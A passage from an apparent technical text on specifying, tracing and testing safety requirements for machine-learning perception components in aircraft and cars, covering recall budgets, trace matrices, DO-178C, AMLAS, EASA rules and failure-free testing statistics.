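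Pai accepts that the images are not independent but defends the method because it assumes independence only to set the requirements, not to verify them. A tester cannot measure a recall of 0.9 on single images, put it into the binomial formula and conclude that the component meets its budget. The tester has to check all ten requirements on correlated images like those the camera would deliver.

This is a reasonable defence of 0.9 as a development target, since the training team needs a number to work towards and this one has a clear origin. It is a weaker argument for safety. Pai says that the requirements meet the safety objective "by construction". But the network that always misses one sign in ten meets the recall requirement and still violates the budget for the whole component, which only a direct test of that budget would reveal.

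The tester therefore has to run the complete component on recorded approaches and count each approach as one trial. Ten thousand images of 50 signs provide evidence about only 50 signs. Although the derivation gives the training team an easier target, the tester still has to show that the component fails in fewer than 2 in 10,000 approaches. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 15,000 independent approaches without a failure.

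Requirements can also refer to sequences of images from the start. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) presents a formal language for this purpose. In one example, the box that a perception system draws around each car it detects must overlap with itself by at least 10% of its area across a batch of three frames. For the sign detector, a similar requirement could limit how many images in a row the network may miss.

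### The same calculation for a stopped car

Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, take a similar step for a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The car's detector processes ten scans a second from lidar, which measures distance with laser light. A tracker stores the positions of detected objects and drops a vehicle only after the detector misses it in nine consecutive scans. Using physics and simulation, the team found that in the worst case, at 40 km/h, interrupting braking for about half a second leads to a crash. That is another five scans, so a crash requires at least 14 misses. An approach contains at most 55 scans.

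The team measured the detector's miss rate on a public dataset of daytime summer driving and counted crowded scenes separately. To allow for sampling error, they used the upper end of a 99% confidence interval in the formula rather than the measured rate.

| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Test scans | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper limit used | 6.7% | 11.0% |
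| Chance of 14 or more misses in an approach | about 1 in 90,000 | about 1 in 500 |

Crowded scenes made up about 4% of the data but contributed almost nine-tenths of the calculated risk, even though the detector missed vehicles slightly less often in them. This happened because there were only 67 scans of crowded scenes, so the true miss rate could have been much higher than the measured one, and the formula magnified the difference. Collecting more crowded scenes might have cut the calculated risk without any change to the detector.

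The calculation gives about 1 crash in 10,000 approaches across both kinds of scene. The team assumed a stopped car at every junction and a junction every 500 metres, which means 80 approaches an hour at 40 km/h and about one crash every 125 hours of driving. This is meant as an upper limit, and several of its assumptions are deliberately pessimistic. For instance, the team counted any 14 misses as a crash, although some patterns of 14 would be harmless. Even so, the limit is far too high to support a claim that the car is safe.

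The result is also not a dependable upper limit, because the calculation treats misses as independent. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that a detector that misses an unusual car once will probably miss it in every later scan, and they propose separate formulas for typical and unusual cars. Their method already allows the formula to vary with the cause of the errors. Errors that occur when rain distorts the measured position of an oncoming car may be independent from one scan to the next, whereas errors due to the car's reflective surface will recur in every scan.

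Salay and colleagues calculated a crash probability from measured miss rates, while Pai derived a miss rate from a budget. The same equations work in both directions. Starting from a budget gives developers a target before they have a model. Once they have one, they can use its measured miss rates to see which conditions contribute most to the risk.

### What the derivation leaves out

A network that reported a sign in every image would have perfect recall and would satisfy all ten of Pai's requirements, because Pai considers only approaches where a sign is present and assumes that nothing else in the scene resembles one. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), which reuses the stopped-car case, also covers only missed objects. Pai acknowledges that leaving out false alarms makes the requirements too optimistic, and suggests extending the binomial model to cover more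 than two outcomes per image.

The omission matters for the choice of threshold. Lowering it from 6 to 5 makes missed signs rarer but false confirmations more common. Suppose the network wrongly detects a sign in 5% of images that contain none, again independently. A set of 12 images then produces a false confirmation about once in 90,000 sets with a threshold of 6, and about once in 5,400 with a threshold of 5. The component has only one set of images in which to miss each sign, but ten minutes of taxiing without signs provide 500 separate sets in which it could raise a false alarm. The chance of a false alarm in those ten minutes is about 0.6% with the higher threshold and 9% with the lower one. Both figures exceed the 0.4% per flight that the fault tree allows for all alert malfunctions combined. A complete derivation would have to set limits for misses and false detections together.

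Pai also assumes that the camera works normally, is correctly calibrated and doesn't shake, and that the data arrive uncorrupted. Raindrops on the lens or vibration could break these assumptions. Machine learning researchers usually treat robustness to such disturbances separately from ordinary accuracy, but Pai argues that a failure on a disturbed image shows that the team described the operating domain inadequately. The aviation industry similarly regards poor robustness in conventional software as a flaw in the requirements. Pai therefore suggests dividing the permitted error rate of 0.124 between disturbed and normal images, but leaves the method for future work. Any share reserved for disturbed images would make the target for normal images stricter.

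The hardest omission to correct is the operating domain, since any miss rate holds only for a given mix of images. According to Cima and colleagues, the data used in development and the data that arrive in operation must both be independent samples from the same distribution. Nobody can write down that distribution for images, because even a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers, and realistic scenes occupy a tiny, irregular part of the possible combinations.

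Teams instead describe the domain with measurable quantities, including external conditions (such as location and time of day) and image properties (such as brightness and contrast). They can then check whether their data have the expected spread of each quantity. Data with too few night scenes are certainly unrepresentative, but data that match on every listed quantity may still differ in one that nobody listed, such as the condition of the paint on the signs.

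### When nobody can define the correct output

A recall target sets how often the network must be right, which assumes that someone can tell when it is. This is easy for a No Entry sign, because such signs follow a standard design. "Pedestrian" is much harder to define, since it might or might not include a child on a scooter, a worker half inside a manhole, or someone stepping out of a parked car. Engineers can decide such cases as they come across them, but they can't list them all in advance.

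Engineers can specify more about what the vehicle needs from the detector. Salay and colleagues cite a study of pedestrian crossings that begins with the requirement that the car shall stop if a pedestrian is crossing. The researchers derived from this a requirement that the detector locate pedestrians to within 50 centimetres of their actual position. A tester can check that distance, but the requirement still doesn't define "pedestrian".

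In practice, the people who label the images decide what counts as a pedestrian. Cima and colleagues describe the "true function" that a model is supposed to learn as only an abstraction, and expect labels to differ slightly each time a person produces them. A measured recall of 0.9 therefore means that the network found 90% of the pedestrians the annotators marked. If the annotators overlooked people in dark clothing at night, a network that also overlooks them will not have a lower measured recall as a result.

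*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, a 2022 paper by Hu and colleagues that Pai cites, proposes human performance as the standard. It bases reliability requirements on changes to an image that do not affect human vision. If people still recognise a pedestrian in a photograph darkened by a certain amount, the network should too. With this approach, engineers do not have to define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. They need only measure how much darkening, blur or fog people can tolerate, and testers can then apply that limit to any number of images.

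However, human performance is an incomplete standard for safety. People fail to see pedestrians in thick fog, and a requirement based on human eyesight would allow the network to miss them there too. A careful driver compensates by slowing down, so the vehicle needs a separate requirement to do the same. To derive a failure probability from the standard, engineers also need to know how often each degree of darkness or fog occurs, so they again face the problem of describing the operating domain.

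Another approach is to assume that the first specification will be incomplete and use failures to improve it. In *From Failure to Alignment*, Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) tested an automated braking system in a driving simulator. An evolutionary algorithm generated scenarios with different combinations of pedestrian size, clothing, crossing direction and weather. The car failed to brake properly in some scenarios with children, people crossing from left to right, or bad weather.

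For each failure, the developers can change the system, make the requirement more precise, or state the limits of the operating domain more clearly. Bennaceur and colleagues discard failures from scenarios outside the intended domain, and treat a failure in extreme fog as a sign that the developers had not described that domain fully enough. They don't claim the search finds every failure, since it can vary only the features in the scenario generator.

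Of these remedies, only changing the system makes the car better at braking. The other two change what counts as a failure, so a developer could misuse them to hide an inconvenient result. Excluding extreme fog is legitimate if the car can recognise the fog and stop driving. A developer cannot exclude children in the same way, because any street with pedestrians will have children on it.

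## Tracing requirements through data, training and tests

An engineer could trace the sign detector's recall target of 0.9 back through the voting rule to an alert that fails to sound. A large product can have thousands of requirements, and many of the people who wrote them will have left long before the product is retired, so teams write such connections down. The usual definition of traceability, from *An Analysis of the Requirements Traceability Problem* (Gotel and Finkelstein, 1994), is "the ability to describe and follow the life of a requirement", both forwards and backwards. Backward tracing leads from a requirement to the hazard, regulation or person behind it, and forward tracing leads to the design and code that implement it and the tests that check it. From studies of more than 100 practitioners, Gotel and Finkelstein concluded that most problems were with backward tracing, because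 teams kept poor records of where their requirements came from.

### A small trace matrix

Engineers often keep the links in a table called a trace matrix. An invented extract for the aircraft emergency braking system might look like this:

| Requirement | Reason | Design element | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1. Confirm a sign when at least 6 of 12 results are detections | Budget for missed signs in the fault tree | Voting module | T1, T2 |
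| R2. Alert the crew within 0.1 seconds of a confirmation | Time the pilot needs to brake | Braking controller | T3 |
| R3. Report a fault if the camera image freezes | Camera failure found in the FMEA | Image comparison module | None |
| None | None | Brake self-test | None |

R3 has no test. Somebody found the hazard, wrote a requirement and built a module, but nobody has checked that the module works. The last row shows the opposite problem, software with no requirement. It may be left over from an earlier project, in which case the team should remove it, or it may do something necessary that nobody wrote down.

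The links also show what a change affects. If the team lowers the threshold in R1 from 6 detections to 5, it has to repeat T1 and T2 and recalculate the fault tree. Without the backward link, a programmer might assume the threshold was safe to change.

There is some evidence that this record-keeping helps developers. In *Do Developers Benefit from Requirements Traceability When Evolving and Maintaining a Software System?* (2015), Mäder and Egyed asked 71 people to change existing programs, giving them trace links for half of the tasks. With links, people worked 24% faster on average and produced 50% more correct solutions. The participants received the links ready-made, so these results don't account for the work of creating and maintaining them.

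*Preventing Defects* (Rempel and Mäder, 2016) studied 24 medium-sized and large open-source projects and found that components with more complete trace links had fewer defects, a statistically significant relationship. The links may not be the cause, since careful developers probably both keep better records and write better code. Companies struggle to keep complete records when a regulator asks for them. *Strategic Traceability for Safety-Critical Projects* (2013), by Mäder, Jones and colleagues, reported significant gaps between the trace links that the US Food and Drug Administration prescribes for medical device software and those that manufacturers had filed.

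### The chain for airborne software

Developers of airborne software must connect its behaviour to documented requirements and show by testing that it meets each one, as *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, explains. The US standards body RTCA sets out the details in *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification* (2011), known to engineers as DO-178C.

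Developers start with the system requirements that the software must help meet. They use these to write high-level requirements, which state what the software must do, and then low-level requirements, which are detailed enough for a programmer to write the code without further information. Each level links to the one above, and the code links to the low-level requirements. Test cases link to the requirements they check, and test results link to the test cases. Sometimes a design choice creates a requirement that doesn't come from any higher-level one, such as a limit on how many images the computer may store. The developers must explain why it exists and pass it to the safety assessment team, who will not have considered it.

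Testers write tests from the requirements and then measure structural coverage, which shows which parts of the code the tests exercised. If some code never ran, a test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may have no purpose. Coverage can therefore reveal the problem in the last row of the matrix even if nobody has listed the brake self-test there.

Suppose the controller sounds an alert if it has confirmed a sign, the aircraft is moving and the crew has not muted the system. A single test in which the alert sounds could run every statement. Adding a second test in which it stays silent would cover both outcomes of the decision. For the most critical software, testers must also show that each of the three conditions can change the outcome by itself. Four tests are enough: one in which the alert sounds, and three that each reverse a different condition.

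| Assurance level | Links from requirements to code | Structural coverage |
|---|---|---|
| A | Required | Every statement, both outcomes of every decision, and the separate effect of each condition |
| B | Required | Every statement and both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Required | Every statement |
| D | Not required | None |

Level E has no objectives. At level D, a conventional version of the braking alert would need links from system requirements to high-level requirements and tests, but not to the code. At level C, the links have to reach the code. *Runway Sign Classifier* uses level C for its related detector.

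### Where the chain breaks

Much of a learned component is ordinary software. The voting module in the braking system has a requirement, a few lines of code and some tests. A programmer can easily write a low-level requirement even for the code that runs the network, because it mostly multiplies inputs by weights and adds up the results.

Each weight in a neural network can affect its answers to many images, and nobody can say which requirement a particular weight implements or what would justify a value of 0.31 instead of 0.32.

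Structural coverage doesn't help either. Every image typically goes through the same sequence of calculations, so a single photograph of an empty taxiway may run practically every statement in the network's code without providing any evidence that the network can find a sign.

The loss matters most for unwanted behaviour. In conventional software, an unwanted function usually has its own code, which coverage analysis can expose. A classifier that uses snow as evidence for a bear also has an unwanted function, but there is no separate code for it. Military & Aerospace Electronics notes that engineers need explainability tools to find out why a model reached a conclusion. Such tools can help them discover the snow problem, but the weights still aren't an implementation of written requirements.

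### Tracing to data and training

Developers can still trace requirements to their own choices, including the training images, labelling instructions, model type and training settings. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides this work into six stages. AMLAS, from the University of York, mainly covers models that learn from labelled examples and do not change in use. At each stage, developers produce evidence and add a part to the component's safety case, a structured argument that the component is acceptably safe for a stated use.

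Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, apply the six stages to a self-driving car's detector for stop signs:

| Stage | What the team settles or records | Stop sign example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The component's safety requirements, whatever technology it uses | Detect a sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres; report a non-existent sign in under 1% of frames; locate signs to within 1.2 metres |
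| 2. Model requirements | The same needs as measurable targets for the model | Mean average precision of at least 0.90 across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, lighting, obstruction and damage |
| 3. Data | Data requirements, datasets and a log of how the team produced them | Only signs found on UK roads; samples for each workable combination of conditions |
| 4. Training | A log of decisions, and results on internal test data | Start from a network trained for an autonomous truck |
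| 5. Verification | Results on data kept apart from development | Add difficult cases, such as partly hidden signs in fog and low light |
| 6. Deployment | Assumptions about hardware and surroundings, and integration tests | Repeat the tests after compressing the weights for the car's computer |

In the third stage, the data requirements partly replace the low-level requirements. Paterson and colleagues sort them under four properties. Data are relevant if they resemble what the component will receive in use, and complete if they cover the conditions in the model requirements. They are accurate if collection and labelling introduce no unacceptable errors, and balanced if every class has enough samples.

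A dataset can meet such requirements and still be unsuitable. In the example, the images come from Germany, so the team removes those with signs that UK roads don't have. The remaining images meet the requirement on signs but still show traffic driving on the right. The labelling requirement is that each box must enclose the whole stop sign, even if the sign is partly hidden. The evidence given is staff training in how to label partly hidden vehicles, not signs. This may be a mistake in the example, but in a real project the link between requirement and evidence would look complete to anyone who didn't compare the two texts.

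A more serious weakness in the link between the first and second stages is that a detector can meet the model requirement but fail the safety requirement. Mean average precision is a score from 0 to 1 that combines how many signs a detector finds with how many of its detections are correct. A detector that finds the stop sign in 90% of frames and never raises a false alarm scores 0.90, which meets the model requirement. But it misses the sign in 10% of frames, twice as many as the safety requirement allows.

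Paterson and colleagues ask the team to justify the overlap threshold, but part of the justification they outline has the implication backwards. They propose to show that every box that fails the overlap test also breaks the 1.2-metre limit. For safety, the team needs to show the converse, that every box that breaks the limit also fails the test. Otherwise, a detector could score well while placing signs too far from their true positions.

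The logs from the third and fourth stages record provenance, meaning where the data and the model came from. For a sign detector, a useful record would identify the airport, date and camera for each image, the version of the instructions that the annotators followed, any later processing, and the exact datasets and settings behind each trained model. If the team discovers that annotators in March left out signs that were more than half hidden, it can use the record to find the affected images, the models trained on them and the test results that relied on them. Without the record, the team might have to discard everything. Provenance narrows the search but can't show which images caused the network to miss a particular sign. The team still has to correct the labels, retrain the network and see whether the miss disappears.

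Several groups have used AMLAS, including teams working on a treatment adviser for sepsis, pedestrian emergency braking and wildfire alerts. When a system for diagnosing prostate cancer was in clinical use, staff encountered a hazard that its designers had not identified. The system classified a sample correctly but marked too little of the affected tissue, which led the team to re-examine the original hazard analysis. These cases are evidence that developers can apply the method in different fields, but they include no comparison of products built with and without it. Paterson and colleagues still list the choice of precise metrics and the safety justification for data requirements as open questions.

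### From 1 in 100 million per hour to a recall target

A second York project traced one vehicle hazard down to the numbers a training team would use. In *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) consider a car that keeps itself in the centre of its lane on a US highway. The car is 1.8 metres wide and travels in a 3.7-metre-wide lane at a constant 31 metres per second (about 112 km/h). A neural network finds the lane markings in the camera images, a tracker estimates how far the car is from the centre, and a controller steers.

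| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | Leave the safe area of the road with a probability below 1 in 100 million per hour |
| Perception | Misjudge the car's sideways position by more than 0.66 metres for no more than 143 frames in a row, with a failure probability of 4.7 in a billion per hour; extrapolate old markings for no more than 0.94 seconds |
| Lane detector | Limit position errors, false markings, missed markings, and runs of frames without a detection |
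| Model | Accuracy of at least 0.889, recall above 0.910, precision above 0.995, and mean squared error below 0.66 metres |

Shahbeigi and colleagues argue that a traditional requirement, such as "When lane markings are visible, the lane detector shall output the detected lane positions", is not specific enough for a learned component. Their template adds the conditions in which the requirement applies, the metric (such as precision, the share of reported markings that are real), the threshold, the number of inputs to measure it on, the permitted failure probability and the confidence in the result. They also tie each model requirement to parts of the operating domain. A team using this method starts with one set of conditions, such as sunshine, then adds others, such as rain, until the parts cover everything that might affect the model. It also records the factors it leaves out, so that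 a reviewer can question the choice.

Each link in the matrix points to a written justification, which is good practice because readers can check the reasoning. Several of the justifications are weak, however.

The accuracy target has the longest derivation. Shahbeigi and colleagues require the probability of 143 wrong frames in a row to stay below 6 in 10 billion, and they assume that errors become 5% more likely with each frame. If p is the probability of an error in the first frame, their published limit matches this calculation:

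p × 1.05p × 1.05²p × … × 1.05¹⁴²p < 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, so p < 0.027.

A maximum error rate of 0.027 means an accuracy of at least 0.973. The paper then adopts 0.889, which allows about four times as many errors. Its only explanation is that the result was balanced against offline test results and safeguards elsewhere in the system.

The figure of 0.973 isn't reliable either. In the formula, a probability that starts at 0.027 and grows by 5% a frame passes 1 after about 75 frames and reaches about 28 by the last frame. If it is capped at 1, as a probability must be, the same budget allows an error rate of about 0.24, or an accuracy of only 0.76.

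Even the corrected figure depends on the assumed 5% growth, which may be far too low. If the network instead made a fresh error in 1 frame in 1,000, and each error had a 90% chance of continuing into the next frame, its accuracy would be about 0.99. At the 100 frames a second implied by the study's figures, a run of 143 errors would still occur about once in 9,000 hours, roughly 24,000 times as often as the perception requirement allows. As with the sign detector, the length of the runs matters more than the average error rate. Shahbeigi and colleagues do require developers to eliminate errors that always recur on the same input, rather than assign them a probability.

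The recall and precision requirements combine the stricter error limit of 0.027 with a limit of 0.798 on the share of frames in which the network reports no marking. This second limit comes from the requirement that the network report a marking at least once in every 94 frames. The value 0.798 is the 94th root of 6 in 10 billion, which is correct only if each frame is independent of the last. That assumption conflicts with the other half of the derivation, which assumes that errors come in runs.

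The resulting targets also make the accuracy requirement of 0.889 redundant. If recall is at least 0.910 and precision at least 0.995, errors can't exceed about 9.5% of cases, so accuracy can't fall below 0.905. On a highway where most images contain markings, a model that meets both targets could still fall well short of 0.973 accuracy.

The last target limits the mean squared error to 0.66 metres, which is the wrong unit because squaring errors in metres gives square metres. If the limit is 0.66 square metres, the typical error could reach 0.81 metres, which breaks the perception requirement. To match an error of 0.66 metres, the limit would need to be about 0.44 square metres.

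The paper is short and leaves the full derivations to later work, which may correct some of these problems. Readers can find the problems only because the paper includes its reasoning as well as its numbers.

### What a trace link proves

Software that looks for missing links in the trace matrix would not detect these weaknesses, because every model requirement has a parent and every link has a justification. A link from the perception requirement to an accuracy of 0.889 records somebody's judgement that the figure follows from the requirement, but does not prove that judgement correct.

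Some links are easier to check than others. A team can confirm that a model came from a particular dataset by comparing file fingerprints and, if necessary, repeating the training. A tester can run the code behind R1 and see whether it confirms a sign after six detections. But it takes engineering judgement to decide whether an accuracy target is strict enough to keep a car in its lane, so someone has to examine the argument for that target.

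*Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) discusses translating a requirement from ordinary language into a formal version that a computer can check. It describes approval of the formal version as "a recorded act, not a proof of its fidelity". A program can correctly confirm that a design meets the formal version even if that version leaves out part of what the engineers needed.

Tan tried the approach on the structural analysis of part of an aircraft wing, using an AI system to write the program that drew the part. The drawing program passed all 23 automatic checks. The calculated stresses were also favourable, but Tan had decided in advance to accept them only with enough evidence that the results no longer changed as the calculation became more detailed. That evidence was insufficient, so the stress criteria went to an engineer for judgement instead of passing. A trace matrix that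 recorded only "stress calculated, below limit" would not have shown that the evidence was insufficient. Tan ran the trial alone on a single part, so it illustrates the rule but doesn't show how well the rule would work in a company.

### What machine-learning teams do

Interviews with practitioners suggest that teams can trace requirements as far as the learned component but have trouble going further. *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 19 people at five companies that work on automated driving. One interviewee described a conventional process that starts with a limit of one collision in a billion hours and breaks it down into requirements for smaller and smaller parts of the system. Another rejected the V-model for automated driving, arguing that requirements could never capture everything the vehicle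 has to do.

Most of the difficulty lay in translating a function's requirements into requirements for the data. One participant could estimate from a function's requirements how accurate the system had to be, but could not tell how precisely annotators had to draw their boxes. The developers first had to work out what accuracy they needed from the data, and information got lost in each translation. Another participant's clients gave clear, precise requirements that were impossible to meet with the data they supplied. Seven of the 19 participants discussed traceability. One wanted a record of exactly which data had trained each model, but described full traceability as a goal the company had not yet reached.

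Labelling instructions are requirements too, and they often change during a project. For *RE for AI in Practice* (2025), Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues interviewed 20 people from six companies and four research organisations. Companies generally described their instructions as traceable documents with version control, but participants also complained of missing version control, informal updates and instructions that teams made up while collecting data. Annotators were unsure whether a construction worker counted as a pedestrian, and some did not know why they were labelling certain things. One participant estimated that correcting labelling errors caused by a tight budget cost three times as much as doing the work properly at the start.

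If the labelling instructions change halfway through a project and nobody records the change, two images in the same dataset may follow different definitions of a pedestrian. The recall measured on that dataset then has no single meaning, even if the trace matrix correctly links it to a safety requirement.

*An Exploratory Study of V-Model in Building ML-Enabled Software* (Wu, 2024) reports interviews with 11 developers and machine-learning scientists at nine software companies outside the car industry. One team had planned to run its language model when a user saved a sentence. The model worked so well that the team decided to run it after every new word, and the extra load caused an urgent problem on launch day. The interviewed developer agreed that a written requirement and a design review could have prevented the problem. Other participants had trouble telling whether a fault lay in the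 model or in the software around it.

From such accounts, Wu derived eight recommendations, including treating data as a component with its own requirements, design and validation. Wu knew of no organisation that had adopted the V-model for machine learning, and suggested that its heavy documentation and slow response to change may be the reason. The study can't show that the model would help, because the participants came from Wu's own professional network and discussed only how it might help them. The car companies' experience suggests a more limited use, in which engineers apply the V-model to the whole product and develop data requirements by trial and revision.

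### Aviation's new rules

Aviation is developing a replacement for the missing links between requirements and weights. The EU regulator EASA calls its approach learning assurance, which aims to find and correct errors in the learning process rigorously enough to justify confidence in the result. EASA draws the process as a W, made of two Vs side by side. In the first V, developers set requirements for the learned component, prepare the data, train the model and verify it. In the second, they convert the trained model into software for the aircraft's computer, verify the converted model and check it against the original requirements. The second V is necessary because conversion can change the model's outputs, for example by rounding its weights.

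*EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025. The proposal sets general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses by 10 September. A second proposal will adapt the general standards to particular areas of aviation.

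In June 2026, EASA also released a new edition of its concept paper on AI. Tan writes that the 2024 edition covered two levels, assistance to humans and cooperation between humans and AI. Ryan reports that the new edition adds a third level, advanced automation, in which the user may be remote or absent, and extends the work to reinforcement learning and symbolic AI. The concept paper therefore goes further than the proposed rules. A system that only alerts the crew to a No Entry sign would probably fall under the first level.

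The industry standard that would supply much of the detail is also unfinished, and Tan still lists it as a draft in 2026. SAE and EUROCAE, the American and European standards bodies, are writing it together as ARP6983 and ED-324. It defines a development lifecycle for the learned parts of aviation systems. Developers of a learned braking alert can already follow the W-shaped process and keep the records it calls for, but they have neither final EASA rules nor a finished industry standard to show compliance with.

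## Testing a component that is allowed to fail, and retesting it after changes

The sign detector in the aircraft braking system is allowed to leave up to 2 signs in 10,000 unconfirmed, so a tester can't judge whether it meets this requirement from a single miss alone, or from the absence of misses alone. The judgment also depends on how many signs were tested and how they were chosen, and it may no longer hold if the team later retrains the network.

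### Trials without a failure

Suppose that the component fails on each approach to a sign with probability p, and that the approaches are independent. The chance of n approaches in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, the tester needs enough approaches to bring this chance down to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

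The approximation works because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. For the braking system's budget of 2 in 10,000, it gives about 15,000 approaches.

The 95% confidence here means that a component that fails more often than the budget allows would have at most a 5% chance of getting through 15,000 approaches without a failure. It does not mean that the component has a 95% probability of meeting its budget. That probability also depends on what the tester had reason to believe before the test. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, warn that people use both kinds of confidence to make the same decisions, although the two have radically different meanings.

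A test that tolerates no failures also rejects many good components. A component that fails on 5 signs in 100,000, a quarter of its budget, would still have less than an even chance of passing. A tester can improve its chances by allowing a failure or two, but the test must then be longer:

| Failures allowed | Approaches needed for 95% confidence | Chance that this component passes |
|---|---|---|
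| 0 | about 15,000 | 47% |
| 1 | about 23,700 | 67% |
| 2 | about 31,500 | 79% |

The tester has to choose a row before starting, because planning for no failures, seeing one and then extending the test to 23,700 approaches gives a bad component two chances to pass.

### Targets beyond the reach of testing

The lane-keeping car discussed earlier had a limit of 1 failure in 100 million hours. By the same rule, showing that it meets this limit takes about 300 million hours of driving without a failure. Running day and night, one car would need 34,000 years and a fleet of 1,000 cars would need 34 years.

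Two papers from 1993 made this problem well known. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A single copy would run for more than a million years, on average, before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

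They also examined reliability growth models, which use the failures found so far to predict how reliable a program will be after the next repair. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. Extending the trend to the one-in-a-billion target would mean removing 23 bugs, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. For the other five programs in the experiment, the wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. The waits are long because the bugs that cause failures most often tend to appear first, leaving the ones that rarely do.

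Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. An observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees t₀ hours without a failure should put the chance of another t hours without one at t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore even, and an even chance of surviving a billion hours requires a billion failure-free hours of testing.

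Littlewood and Strigini then looked for other evidence that could make up the difference. One candidate is the development method's record. If ten comparable projects have all met their targets, an observer with no other information should put the next one's chance of success at 11 in 12, which leaves a lot of doubt for a system that might kill people. Another candidate is mathematical proof, but a proof can contain mistakes, and it applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, which may differ from the real ones. They accepted that combining such evidence would support stronger claims, but not claims several orders of magnitude stronger.

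### Replies to the 1993 papers

The most direct reply is to test faster than real time. Butler and Finelli had already calculated that this could work for a system that rarely has to act. If a system receives one input a month and a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, testing takes 16 days instead of a million years. The sign detector also benefits, because each approach gives it about 1.2 seconds of video. A single computer could replay 15,000 recorded approaches in five hours, although collecting that many suitable recordings would take much longer.

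Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back on the debate in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and agreed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. What these tests can show is then limited by how far engineers can trust the simulator and the program that checks each answer. If simulated fog is easier to see through than real fog, a billion simulated approaches will not reveal the problem. They also rejected the idea, which others had attributed to them, that no software can ever be shown to have a failure probability below some fixed figure, such as 1 in 10,000. The limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

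Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Airborne software guidance avoids failure probabilities, but the general industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, while acknowledging that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

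Zhao and colleagues offer a more formal way to use earlier evidence. Bayesian statistics normally requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before the test, and few engineers could justify one. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is below 2 in 100,000." Many prior distributions fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion.

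Write θ for the assessor's prior confidence that the failure rate is at most ε, the developers' goal, and p for the less demanding rate the test has to demonstrate. After n trials without a failure, the worst case puts the probability θ at exactly ε and the rest just above p, where a bad component is hardest to catch. The confidence that the true rate is at most p is then at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

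For the braking system, p is 2 in 10,000. With a goal ten times stricter, 95% confidence requires:

| Prior confidence that the component meets the stricter goal | Approaches without a failure |
|---|---|
| 50% | about 16,400 |
| 80% | about 8,700 |
| 90% | about 4,200 |

Strong prior evidence can therefore shorten the test by more than two-thirds, but weak evidence does not shorten it at all. Even with 90% prior confidence that the car meets a goal ten times stricter than its limit of 1 in 100 million hours, the test would still require 83 million hours of driving. Zhao and colleagues accept that some targets will remain unachievable.

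The prior confidence also needs evidence. They suggest relying on simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional means, and on the share of similar systems that turned out to be free of safety faults. A new network trained on new images has neither kind of evidence, so the method helps least with the learned component.

A prior that is cautious for one question may give an optimistic answer when an assessor reuses it for another. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) derive the worst case for a different question, the chance that the software will handle its next m uses without failing, and find that it requires a different prior.

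### How many images for the per-image target

Pai's requirement of a 0.9 recall on single images calls for a different calculation, because the network will certainly miss some of the test images. The tester needs to know how far the measured miss rate could be from the true one. Hoeffding's inequality gives a limit that holds whatever the distribution of the images. For η independent samples,

Pr(measured rate differs from true rate by more than ε) ≤ 2e^(−2ηε²),

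where ε now stands for the tolerated error in the measurement. Setting the right-hand side equal to a chosen bound δ and solving for η gives

η ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

Pai's tolerance is 0.012, half the gap between the limits for the true and measured miss rates, and δ is 0.001. The number of samples is then ln(2,000) / 0.000288, which gives the 26,393 mentioned earlier.

The choice of δ is harder to defend than the tolerance, which has a clear purpose. Pai sets δ in proportion to the order of magnitude of the safety objective, but the two need not be similar, because δ is the chance that the test gives a misleading estimate and the objective limits how often the aircraft's alert may fail.

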